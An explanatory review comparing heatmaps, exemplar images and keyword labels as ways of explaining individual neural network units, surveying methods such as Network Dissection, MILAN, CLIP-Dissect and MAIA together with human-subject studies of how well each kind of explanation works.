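# Keyword Labels and Heatmaps for Explaining Neural Network Units, and Which Scales Better

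## What do a heatmap and a keyword label each say about a unit?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of small components. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Nobody decides in advance what each component is for, so researchers have to find out afterwards, and this work is called interpretability. One common approach is to find the inputs that make a single component respond, then explain the response to a person with a picture, such as a heatmap laid over a photograph, or a few words, such as "dog faces". Several groups of researchers prefer words. They argue that words scale because a program can sort and count them, and a large network has far more components than anyone could look at one by one.

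### A unit and the inputs that excite it

A unit is a component of a network whose activity researchers explain on its own. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts anything that turns the network's input into a single number as a unit. Usually it is a neuron, a channel of a convolutional network (a small filter that the network slides across an image), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that re-expresses the numbers in a layer as a few active components out of many. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation.

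Suppose that one channel, in a network that sorts photographs by scene, responds to grass around animals. A cow in a meadow gives a high activation. An empty lawn gives almost none, and neither does a cow in a barn. (The example is only half invented. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describe a unit in a scene classifier that activates on patches of grass near animals and stays inactive on grass with no animal nearby. The cows and the barn are embellishment.)

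A researcher who comes across this unit knows none of that. She has a probing dataset, a large collection of images to run through the network, and she records the unit's activation for each image. The images with the highest activations, or the regions of those images where the unit is most active, are its exemplars. Hernandez and colleagues write the full set as E = {x : f(x) > η}, where x is a patch of an image, f(x) is the unit's activation on that patch and η is a threshold. Since the set of all possible patches is too large to work with, they keep the fifteen images that activate the unit most and mark the regions in each where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile.

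For the grass unit, the fifteen exemplars might show cows, sheep and a zebra, all standing on something green. But exemplars can only come from the probing dataset, so if it contains only farm photographs, they can't show whether the unit also responds to a dog on an artificial football pitch.

### Pictures that look alike

Three kinds of picture circulate in this literature, and two of them are coloured overlays that a newcomer could easily mix up.

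An activation map shows where in an input the unit is active. A convolutional channel outputs a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image, and the map is that grid enlarged to cover the image and displayed as colours. For the meadow picture, the map is bright on the grass around the cow's hooves and dark on the cow. Activation maps are still commonly used. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows the top three images for each selected vision unit alongside their activation maps.

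A saliency map usually starts with a network's decision, such as calling a photograph "pasture", and shows which pixels mattered to it. Some methods trace the output back through the layers; others alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes. The resulting heatmap can be correct without showing which feature of the highlighted region mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woodpecker that a network correctly identifies as a northern flicker. The map highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but can't show whether the colour or the shape mattered. The maps for almost every other bird also highlight the head or upper body.

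In one experiment, *TextCAM* (2025) attaches two small classifiers to the same image network, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. For a picture of a red ball, both classifiers' heatmaps concentrate on the ball, although one classifier is judging shape and the other color. The attached words, "ball" for the first and "red" for the second, distinguish the two explanations.

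Researchers can also compute a saliency map, which shows the pixels that raised a chosen unit's activation. For the grass unit, this map should include the cow, because the unit would be inactive without it. The activation map of the same unit on the same photograph leaves the cow dark. Both maps are correct, but a viewer who reads the activation map as a map of causes will wrongly conclude that the unit detects grass.

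Achtibat and colleagues found that a unit can be strongly active without mattering much to the decision, so they prefer to choose example images by how much the unit contributed to the output.

Feature visualisation needs no photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a program that starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts the image to increase that activation and repeats. Without constraints, this produces an image full of meaningless high-frequency patterns, so practitioners may penalise fine-grained noise, for example, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. The method is useful because it can separate what activates the unit from what merely tends to appear nearby. Photographs of cows often include fences and sky, but a synthesised image should contain a fence only if fences raise the activation.

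A single synthesised image can mislead because it shows only one extreme of what a unit responds to. In one example from the article, a unit's image looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the program had to produce several dissimilar images, some had no eyes, so fur texture became the better guess. Real photographs were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with about the right colour and texture. Another unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, in this case cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. The article also warns that some researchers have used the term "feature visualisation" for saliency methods.

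A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has one activation for each token. The counterpart of an activation map is therefore a passage of text with the active tokens highlighted. A unit similar to the grass unit might be active on the word "field" in a sentence about sheep but not in one about magnetism. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* overlays a heatmap on each unit's top twenty sequences and has a model summarise them in fewer than ten words. The research group EleutherAI instead puts delimiters around the most active tokens before a language model writes the explanation. The marked passage is text that a program can read, so the two kinds of explanation are less distinct for language models than they first appear.

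### What the words commit to

A keyword label is a word or short phrase that names the concept a unit is supposed to respond to. For the grass unit, a method that picks from a fixed list of single words might choose "grass". Hernandez and colleagues, whose method MILAN composes its own phrases, report "grass around animals" for the real unit. A longer description could be "grass beside the legs of large animals, mostly in daylight, with a weaker response to hay and none to lawns". All three could come from the same exemplars, but each is more specific than the one before.

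*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides explanations into those that localise and those that give a meaning, which is roughly the difference between a heatmap and a label. The two also differ in scope. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) calls saliency heatmaps inherently local because each explains one decision about one input, whereas a mapping from a concept to something inside the network is meant to hold in general. A set of exemplars with activation maps falls between a heatmap and a label. It covers many inputs and strongly suggests a meaning, but someone still has to work out that meaning and write it down as a label.

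A keyword label implies something about how a unit will respond to other photographs, so it can be false. An activation map displays only the values the network computed on one photograph, so barring a bug it is accurate, though people can misread it. Saliency maps are less reliable because they depend on a method for assigning credit, and Wan and colleagues warn that such after-the-fact explanations may not reflect the model's true reasoning. Neither kind of map implies anything about other photographs.

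Under the strict reading of a label, which Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) spell out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a unit activates on "all and only" the inputs that express the labelled concept. A label is then wrong if the unit fails to activate on an input that expresses the concept, or activates on one that doesn't. One of their units, in the language model GPT-2 XL, had the machine-written label "days of the week", which was wrong in both ways. The unit activated in a sentence about music class on Wednesdays, as the label predicts, but failed to activate on the day in a sentence about Thursday. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, where the label predicts no activation.

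Recall and precision measure how common these errors are. A label's recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that contain the labelled concept. Its precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both with a probing dataset of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary unit that activates only on pets.

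| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Two of the three pictures that activate the unit show dogs, which gives the 0.67. Three of the six pictures that show animals activate the unit, which gives the 0.5. A label that is too narrow loses recall, and one that is too broad loses precision. For the grass unit, "grass" would have perfect recall but poor precision, because many pictures show lawns that don't activate the unit. "Cows on grass" would lose recall because it misses pictures of sheep on grass. People also tend to give broad labels. Hernandez and colleagues mention a unit that human annotators accurately described as text, although it responds specifically to text on screens.

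Exemplars are a poor way to catch this mistake. The unit is active on all of them, so checking a label against them measures recall. Lawns that leave the grass unit inactive never appear among its exemplars. Oikarinen and colleagues note that perhaps the most common test of a label, in which raters judge whether it fits highly activating inputs, also measures recall, and "animal" would get a perfect score on it.

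Both rates also depend on two choices that the label doesn't specify. The first is how high an activation must be for the unit to count as active. Huang and colleagues count anything above zero, while Hernandez and colleagues use the 99th percentile as the threshold. The second is what the words cover, such as how close a cow must be for the grass to be "around" it. Huang and colleagues had the same problem with "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003, and they remark that such explanations often need explanations of their own.

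An ordinary label describes only the inputs that activate a unit, not what the rest of the network does with the activation. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The label "full stops" would be correct whether the network uses the activation to capitalise the next word or to count sentences.

### The claim that labels scale better

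Hernandez and colleagues write that visualisation leaves much of the interpretation to human users and "cannot be used for large-scale analysis". OpenAI likewise says that people used to inspect language models' neurons by hand, which is hard to do for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. It instead had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) says that visualisation helps people understand a network, but that somebody must typically inspect the results by hand.

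Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, prefer keywords to sentences as well as to pictures. Pictures need human supervision to identify what is wrong with a model. Full sentences, in their view, are informative but hard to use for correcting it. A keyword names a group of errors, and other programs can take that name as input. In their example, the keyword "flower" appears in the captions of ant photographs that a classifier mistakes for bees.

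Kim and colleagues attach their keywords to sets of misclassified images, not to units, so their results are evidence about the usefulness of short text in general and only indirectly about unit labels. The advocates of short text also disagree about how short it should be. Hernandez and colleagues criticise older methods for choosing from a fixed list of labels and so missing unexpected behaviour, and their own phrases are closer to the descriptions that Kim and colleagues find unwieldy.

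"Labels scale better" also combines three claims, each of which could be false on its own. One is that labels take few resources to make and check. OpenAI has generated 307,200 explanations, so labels can clearly be made in bulk, but OpenAI describes the procedure as quite compute-intensive, and an unchecked label is only a guess about a unit.

Labels may be too inaccurate for some uses. OpenAI concedes that the vast majority of its explanations score poorly. Someone who wants a shortlist of units to look at can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a safety assessment.

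The remaining claim is that programs can compute useful things from labels, such as how many units respond to a concept or which of them drive a particular mistake. When Hernandez and colleagues wanted to find units that respond to human faces, they searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth". This saved them from looking at every unit, but they still inspected the units they found by hand, using the exemplar images.

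Even if all three claims hold, heatmaps and exemplars scale badly only as long as a person has to read them. If a program can analyse them directly, labels lose much of their advantage.

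## How are keyword labels produced?

Nearly every method for labelling a unit starts with the unit's activations on a probing dataset. The methods differ mainly in where the words come from. Older methods choose from a list of concepts that people have outlined in photographs, while newer ones take words from a second model trained on captions or general text. The second model provides a larger vocabulary, but any mistakes it makes end up in the labels.

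### Matching a unit to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses photographs already labelled with what they show and where. It combines several annotated collections into one dataset, called Broden, whose labels cover 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

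A program runs all of Broden through the network. For each convolutional unit, it finds the activation that only 0.5% of the positions in the activation maps exceed. It then enlarges each map to the size of the photograph and keeps only the pixels above that threshold, which turns the heatmap into a region with a hard edge. Finally, it overlays this region on the pixels that people marked as grass, for example, and calculates the intersection over union (IoU):

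IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Both counts run over the whole dataset, so one lucky photograph can't earn a unit a high score.

Suppose the unit's region contains 400,000 pixels in total, the grass contains 1,000,000, and the two overlap in 200,000. Together they cover 400,000 + 1,000,000 − 200,000 = 1,200,000 pixels, so the IoU is 200,000 / 1,200,000, or about 0.17. If each pixel counts as an input, the label "grass" has a recall of 0.5, because half of the unit's region is grass, and a precision of 0.2, because the unit is active on a fifth of the grass. The IoU is lower than either because it penalises both kinds of error. (The exact relation is 1/IoU = 1/recall + 1/precision − 1, which here gives 2 + 5 − 1 = 6.)

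The program repeats this for every concept in Broden and gives the unit the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds a lenient cut-off of 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters how many units count as detectors, but not how the networks rank. The 0.5% threshold makes it harder for concepts that fill much of the picture to become labels. If sky made up a quarter of all pixels, a unit active only on sky would cover about 2% of the sky, and its IoU of about 0.02 would be too low for the label.

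Bau and colleagues also acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if it responds to a concept that Broden lacks, even one that people would easily recognise. Sometimes the program uses a substitute label. In one scene classifier, it gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

### Combining concepts

Some units match no single concept well. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the outlines and the IoU score but allowed the label to be a logical formula made with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one unit's label was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

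There are too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with another concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a chosen length. In a scene classifier, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for the same unit lists pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. A person reading it can tell that the unit detects sports fields. But the formula doesn't contain the words "sports field", so a program searching the labels for them would miss the unit.

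Formulas become harder to read when the vocabulary lacks the right concept. Broden has no outlines of vertical rails, so a unit that detects them received "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest were polysemantic. Twenty-eight of those 88 had formulas whose words have no obvious connection, like the one for rails. The formula for a polysemantic unit can look much the same, so somebody had to look at the pictures to tell the two kinds of unit apart.

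The same search works on text if the concepts are properties of sentences. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built the concepts from the 2,000 most common words in the dataset, parts of speech, and how much the two sentences overlap. Some units followed crude rules. One unit that favoured the answer "contradiction" tended to activate when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't.

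Two later papers address the search and the vocabulary. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search that always finds the best formula. It notes that beam search can miss this formula, and that a full search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human outlines with outlines drawn by a model. A user who reads the formulas and notices a missing concept can add it, and the program redraws only the outlines affected by the change. A user could then add vertical rails by typing a few words, although the model might outline them badly.

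### Learning to describe units from people

Hernandez and colleagues dropped the list of concepts and trained a model, MILAN, to write descriptions. To get training examples, they collected exemplars for about 20,000 units in seven vision networks, including image classifiers and image generators, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a unit's fifteen exemplars with the active regions highlighted and summarised those regions in one sentence. Three workers described each unit, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. They were paid eight cents per description, a little under $5,000 in total.

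MILAN uses two models trained on these descriptions. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the exemplars E with the words d. A language model that receives no pictures estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN then chooses the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The second term offsets people's preference for safe, generic wording. In an invented example, a person would describe the grass unit as "grass" with a probability of 0.30 and as "grass around animals" with a probability of 0.20. A captioning model alone would choose "grass". But across all units, people would use "grass" for 5% and "grass around animals" for only 0.1%. With λ = 0.2, the value Hernandez and colleagues chose, "grass" scores −0.60 and "grass around animals" scores −0.23, so MILAN picks the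 more specific phrase. A larger λ would favour specific wording more, but it would also penalise ordinary words such as "the" and make the descriptions clumsy. MILAN only compares fifty candidates, all generated by the captioning model, so it can't pick a good phrase that the model didn't generate.

To test this, Hernandez and colleagues held out one network at a time, trained on the others, and compared the resulting descriptions with ones written by people. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts, so different wordings of the same idea can still score as similar.

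| Network and training images | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The penalty on generic wording helps on all four networks, though barely on the last. The logical formulas score very poorly, but the test is somewhat unfair because BERTScore compares them with ordinary English phrases. Hernandez and colleagues also note that the formulas used a smaller vocabulary than Network Dissection did.

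In the last column, MILAN agrees with people more than people agree with each other. That doesn't make its descriptions better than a person's, because a short, typical phrase can be fairly close to three descriptions that differ widely from one another. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words and use about a thousand different words, whereas the human descriptions average 4.5 words and use 4,597. Three people who look at the same fifteen pictures often write quite different things, so there is no single correct label for a program to reproduce. Hernandez and colleagues present the comparison as a sanity check and say that a better test is whether the descriptions are useful.

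MILAN mislabeled a unit for brass instruments as "noodle dishes". It sometimes gives vague descriptions of unfamiliar concepts, such as "similar color patterns", and sometimes describes the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Its agreement with people was 0.52 when it was trained on some units of an image generator and tested on others from the same network, but only 0.27 when it was trained only on generators and tested on classifiers.

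### Borrowing a model that links pictures and words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without collecting any descriptions of them. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and text belong together. The user supplies the network to be explained, any collection of unlabelled images and any list of words. The default list contains 20,000 common English words.

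CLIP scores every image against every word, which produces a table with one column per word. The program then makes another column from the unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose column matches it best. Ordinary cosine similarity works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng therefore use a criterion much like MILAN's, log p(t | B) − λ log p(t), where t is a word and B is the set of images that activate the unit most. In their version, an image can belong partially to B.

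CLIP-Dissect labelled every unit in five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, in four minutes. Part of its simplicity comes from averaging each activation map into a single number, which discards where in the image the unit was active. For the grass unit, the averages would show that pictures of cows in meadows activate it, but not that the activity is on the grass.

An open vocabulary here is still a list that somebody has to choose, and the choice has a large effect on the labels. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on units in a classifier's output layer, where the right label is the name of the unit's class. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the chosen label and the class name was 0.42 with Broden's vocabulary, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names.

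*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat et al., 2023) introduced FALCON, which also uses CLIP but takes its words from the captions in a large dataset such as LAION-400M. FALCON crops the exemplars to the most active region and compares them with similar images that activate the unit only weakly. A word that fits both groups equally well is unlikely to explain the difference in activation. Cropping recovers some of the location information that CLIP-Dissect discards, but it favours concepts that fit inside the crop. The activation map of the grass unit is dark on the cow, so a tight crop could remove the cow from every exemplar and leave only grass to describe.

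Describe-and-Dissect generates phrases instead of picking words. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, add crops of the active regions to the full images so that the method can use both the detail and the scene. A captioning model, BLIP, captions each exemplar. GPT-3.5 then generates five candidate descriptions of what most of the captions have in common.

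To choose among the candidates, the program has an image generator draw ten pictures for each, then ranks all fifty by how strongly they activate the unit. The final score combines how highly a candidate's pictures rank with how closely they resemble the original exemplars. For the grass unit, "grass around animals" should beat "grass", because pictures generated from "grass" would mostly show empty lawns, which don't activate the unit. The last step therefore mainly checks precision. It does little to rule out labels that are too narrow, because pictures generated from "cows on grass" would activate the unit just as reliably.

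In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) shrink the exemplars into a grid and ask GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, what they have in common, instead of captioning each one separately. GPT-4V tended to refuse when there was no single common concept, so they first discard exemplars that don't resemble the others. This produces a cleaner answer, but it may hide one of a polysemantic unit's concepts. For example, a unit that responds to cats and cars could be labeled "cats" because the car images were discarded.

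Hoang and colleagues then test the label against similar concepts. For "golden retriever", they generate pictures of golden retrievers and of other breeds, such as Pembroke corgis, and calculate the share of pairs in which the golden retriever activates the unit more. A share of 0.5 is no better than chance. Comparing with random pictures would be a much easier test, since the label would pass even if the unit responded to dogs in general.

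### What the strongest exemplars miss

Most of these methods use only the images, or parts of images, that activate a unit most, and several also use the activation map to decide which part of each image to describe. The label therefore leaves out anything about the unit that those images don't show. To measure how much is left out, Oikarinen and Weng (*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, 2024) ablated each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's predictions changed on each image in a standard test set.

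The fifteen images that activated a unit most, the number MILAN uses, accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect on average. The top hundred accounted for 1.5%, the top tenth of all images for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Fifteen images are only 0.03% of the dataset, so each had almost nine times the average effect, but most of the total still came from other images. The 0.26% doesn't prove that labels based on these exemplars are wrong, since the total includes many small changes that may not follow any concept a person could name. Stronger evidence is a unit that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, because its top fifteen images would not show the dogs.

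In response, Oikarinen and Weng use a weighted list of concepts to predict the unit's activation across its whole range. They start with a table of how likely each concept is to be present in each image, based either on human labels or on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A program then looks for a few concepts whose weighted sum predicts the activations. It adds them one at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if another concept wouldn't help enough. One explanation begins

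2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

For an image that almost certainly shows a snowmobile (0.9), might show a ski (0.1) and shows no sled, these three terms predict an activation of 2.78 × 0.9 + 2.60 × 0.1 = 2.76. Anyone can check this prediction against the unit's real activation on new images, which isn't possible with the word "snow" alone. A weighted formula is less convenient for counting, because someone who wants to know how many units respond to sleds has to decide how large the weight must be before a unit counts.

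*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) applies the same idea to logical formulas. The method divides a unit's activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each range. Neither method helps with inputs that the probing dataset doesn't contain.

### Agents that run experiments

A researcher who suspects that the grass unit needs an animal nearby could edit the cow out of a photograph and check how the unit's activation changes. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues automate this kind of experiment in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). Their agent, MAIA, is a vision-language model with tools for finding exemplars, generating and editing images, and summarising results. It is given a question in words, such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?", an example from Bau Lab's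 teaching page *Automated Interpretability*. MAIA proposes an explanation, writes code to test it, reads the unit's activations and chooses what to try next. For instance, it could replace the cow with a sheep and then with a tractor, and change "cows on grass" to "grass around animals" based on the results.

MIT CSAIL, whose researchers had also built MILAN, argues on MAIA's project page that learned captioners are mainly tools for "one-shot hypothesis generation" that describe a unit's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, often with low precision. MAIA can generate inputs outside that set, but it can only discover behaviour that it tests for.

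Later agents have kept MAIA's basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets its agent write code more freely, reuse results from earlier experiments, and display images and text in any format. It also replaces MAIA's GPT-4V with newer models, particularly Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*AnyBottle* (October 2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts and includes a shortened prompt for models that researchers can run on their own machines. The agent starts with exemplars and runs small experiments, each with one to three image prompts or edits. If it hasn't finished after 25 rounds, it must conclude. It returns a specific description for detail and a short label that a program can easily sort.

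An agent's experiments take far more computation than looking up a word. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last block, which could require 51,200 rounds of experiments at 25 rounds per unit. CLIP-Dissect takes four minutes to label five layers of a smaller network. Using an agent is therefore easier to justify for a few dozen suspicious units than for a whole network.

### Labelling units in language models

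For language models, most methods are based on OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2. GPT-4 first receives the five text excerpts that activate a unit most, together with the activations, and writes an explanation. It then receives only the explanation and some new text, and predicts how active the unit will be on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so every label can be scored automatically, without a person having to read it.

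Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that this loop loses detail by converting the activations to a scale from 0 to 10. It can also be hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good explanation or GPT-4's skill at spotting patterns. Oikarinen and Weng add that the same model shouldn't both write the explanation and make predictions from it, because if it misunderstands a concept in the same way both times, the mistake won't lower the score. In their version for images, they use one SigLIP model to produce the explanation and a different one to make the predictions.

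The procedure doesn't require the unit to be a neuron, and researchers soon applied it to sparse autoencoder features. One good reason to use features is that many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to separate these concepts into different features, each of which should be easier to name.

The procedure has changed less than the models that carry it out, and descriptions still usually come from the inputs that activate a unit most. In the 2025 studies that Feldhus and Kopf list, the models writing the descriptions include GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which date from 2024. The largest model they name as the subject of such a study has nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models in use.

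The vocabulary is now as large as the explaining model's own, but this has made the labels less repeatable. Network Dissection gives a unit the same label every time if the dataset and settings stay the same, but a language model may not. Feldhus and Kopf warn that descriptions from language models depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of model, and that even the same prompt can produce different explanations. Two units that respond to the same thing may therefore get different labels, and a program that counts exact matches will treat them as unrelated.

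## What do people learn from heatmaps, and what from words?

An explanation of a unit should help a person predict how the unit will respond to a new input. Researchers have tested pictures of units this way with roughly two thousand people. The most direct comparison of pictures with words, a study of doctors and medical students reading X-rays, instead tested whether an explanation helps someone judge a network's decision. Evidence on how well words explain units therefore has to come partly from experiments that weren't about units.

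### Predicting a unit from pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activates a chosen unit. One was among the photographs in the dataset that activate the unit most strongly, and the other was among those that activate it least. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants also saw reference images, which were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In the main version, nine of these activated the unit strongly and nine activated it least.

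The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs as references, 82% with synthesised images, and close to chance with no references. They were also more confident with real photographs and, when they were right, about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who scored 91% with real photographs and 72% with synthesised images. When the only reference was one strongly activating image, those scores fell to 73% and about 65%, respectively.

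Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference, although 23 people are too few to rule out a modest one. Whether the units came from a published selection of easily interpretable ones or a random draw also made little difference. This is reassuring because papers tend to show the units that are easiest to interpret.

The test is lenient, as Borowski and colleagues intended. Suppose the two photographs for the grass unit show a goat in a paddock and a city street at night. People who believe the unit detects grass will pick the goat, and so will people who believe it detects animals. Their choice counts as correct even though both beliefs about the unit are wrong. A high score therefore shows that people have learned something useful from the pictures, but not that they could write a correct label.

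Participants may not have an idea that they could put into words, since people can match pictures by resemblance without naming what the pictures have in common. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants identified the correct photograph, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

Synthesised images did poorly even though they are supposed to separate what activates a unit from what merely appears nearby. One could object that the test favours real photographs, since participants choose between two real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That's a fair reply, but synthesised images might still be better at showing causes.

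Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. For the grass unit, covering the cow should switch the unit off, and someone who thinks the unit just detects grass would get this wrong. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthesised images and 60% of the time with no pictures, each give or take three or four points. So people learned something about causes from the images, but not much. The synthesised images had no substantial advantage over simpler kinds of picture, although they were supposed to be good for this.

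### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet, the classifier in the first of these experiments, is small and old. Larger networks might be easier to understand, because they have enough units to give each concept its own. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-photograph test on nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They drew 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit.

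Scores with real photographs were around 80% for all nine networks, and most of the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthesised images helped less than real photographs for every network where the researchers tested both. Networks that classified images more accurately weren't easier to interpret.

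Zimmermann and colleagues got a more worrying result when they repeated the test on two of the networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. These are still unusually strong responses, since only about one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more strongly. But accuracy dropped sharply with real reference photographs and fell almost to chance with synthesised ones, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. A good score on the easy version was also a poor predictor of whether a unit would remain understandable on the harder ones.

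The harder test may have been unfair, because reference images of one thing a unit responds to can't always help people predict its response to another. Oikarinen and Weng's unit, for example, responds to both snow and dogs, and images of snow couldn't help anyone predict its response to a dog. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which would suggest distinct kinds of behaviour, but found that the distribution tapers off smoothly. There could still be distinct kinds of behaviour, since two kinds can overlap without producing two peaks. Either way, people who study a unit's exemplars understand mainly its strongest responses.

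Most keyword labels come from those same exemplars, so they have the same problem as pictures. A captioning model might use the exemplars better than a person does, but we can't tell from the two-photograph tests because they don't include labels.

Zimmermann and colleagues also estimated that running their test on each of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. That is around $3.60 per unit, and at the same rate, testing OpenAI's 307,200 GPT-2 neurons would cost about $1.1 million. These totals are only limited evidence that pictures don't scale, because most of the expense comes from asking 30 people about each unit. One answer costs about 12 cents, not much more than the eight cents that MILAN's annotators earned per description. Measuring how much people learn from labels would also require paying for repeated answers, unless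 an automated test could replace the participants.

### Does highlighting help?

The participants in the two-photograph tests saw whole images, with nothing to indicate which part had activated the unit. Heatmaps might help them find that part. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether units with a clearly localised peak in their activation maps are easier to understand, and found no reliable relationship. A heatmap with one bright spot is easy to read, but people may not be able to identify what the spot falls on.

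Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested heatmaps directly in *FaCT*. They built an image classifier that bases its decisions on sparse autoencoder features, and designed it so that each feature's activation can be divided exactly among the image's pixels. The resulting heatmap shows how much each pixel contributed to the activation, without the usual doubt about whether a saliency map assigns credit correctly.

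Thirty-eight volunteers rated sets of ten exemplars from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent each set was. The study used 200 features, and each set had two versions, one with heatmaps and one without. No volunteer saw both versions of the same set. The volunteers also rated 60 ordinary channels, with heatmaps, and found them much less interpretable than the features.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that heatmaps raised the ratings on average, by about half a point for features in an early layer. The largest gains were 3 points, for a feature that responds to a kind of background, and 2.5 points, for one that responds to upward-facing curves. A heatmap would help with curves because it marks the same curve in each of ten photographs whose objects otherwise have nothing obvious in common.

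The size of the half-point gain is uncertain. The plotted comparison covers only features that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and each version of a set went to one of ten groups of volunteers, so only about four people rated it. Some features will have scored low because those four people happened to be strict, and a different four would probably rate them higher even if the heatmaps had no effect. The largest individual gains are especially likely to be exaggerated.

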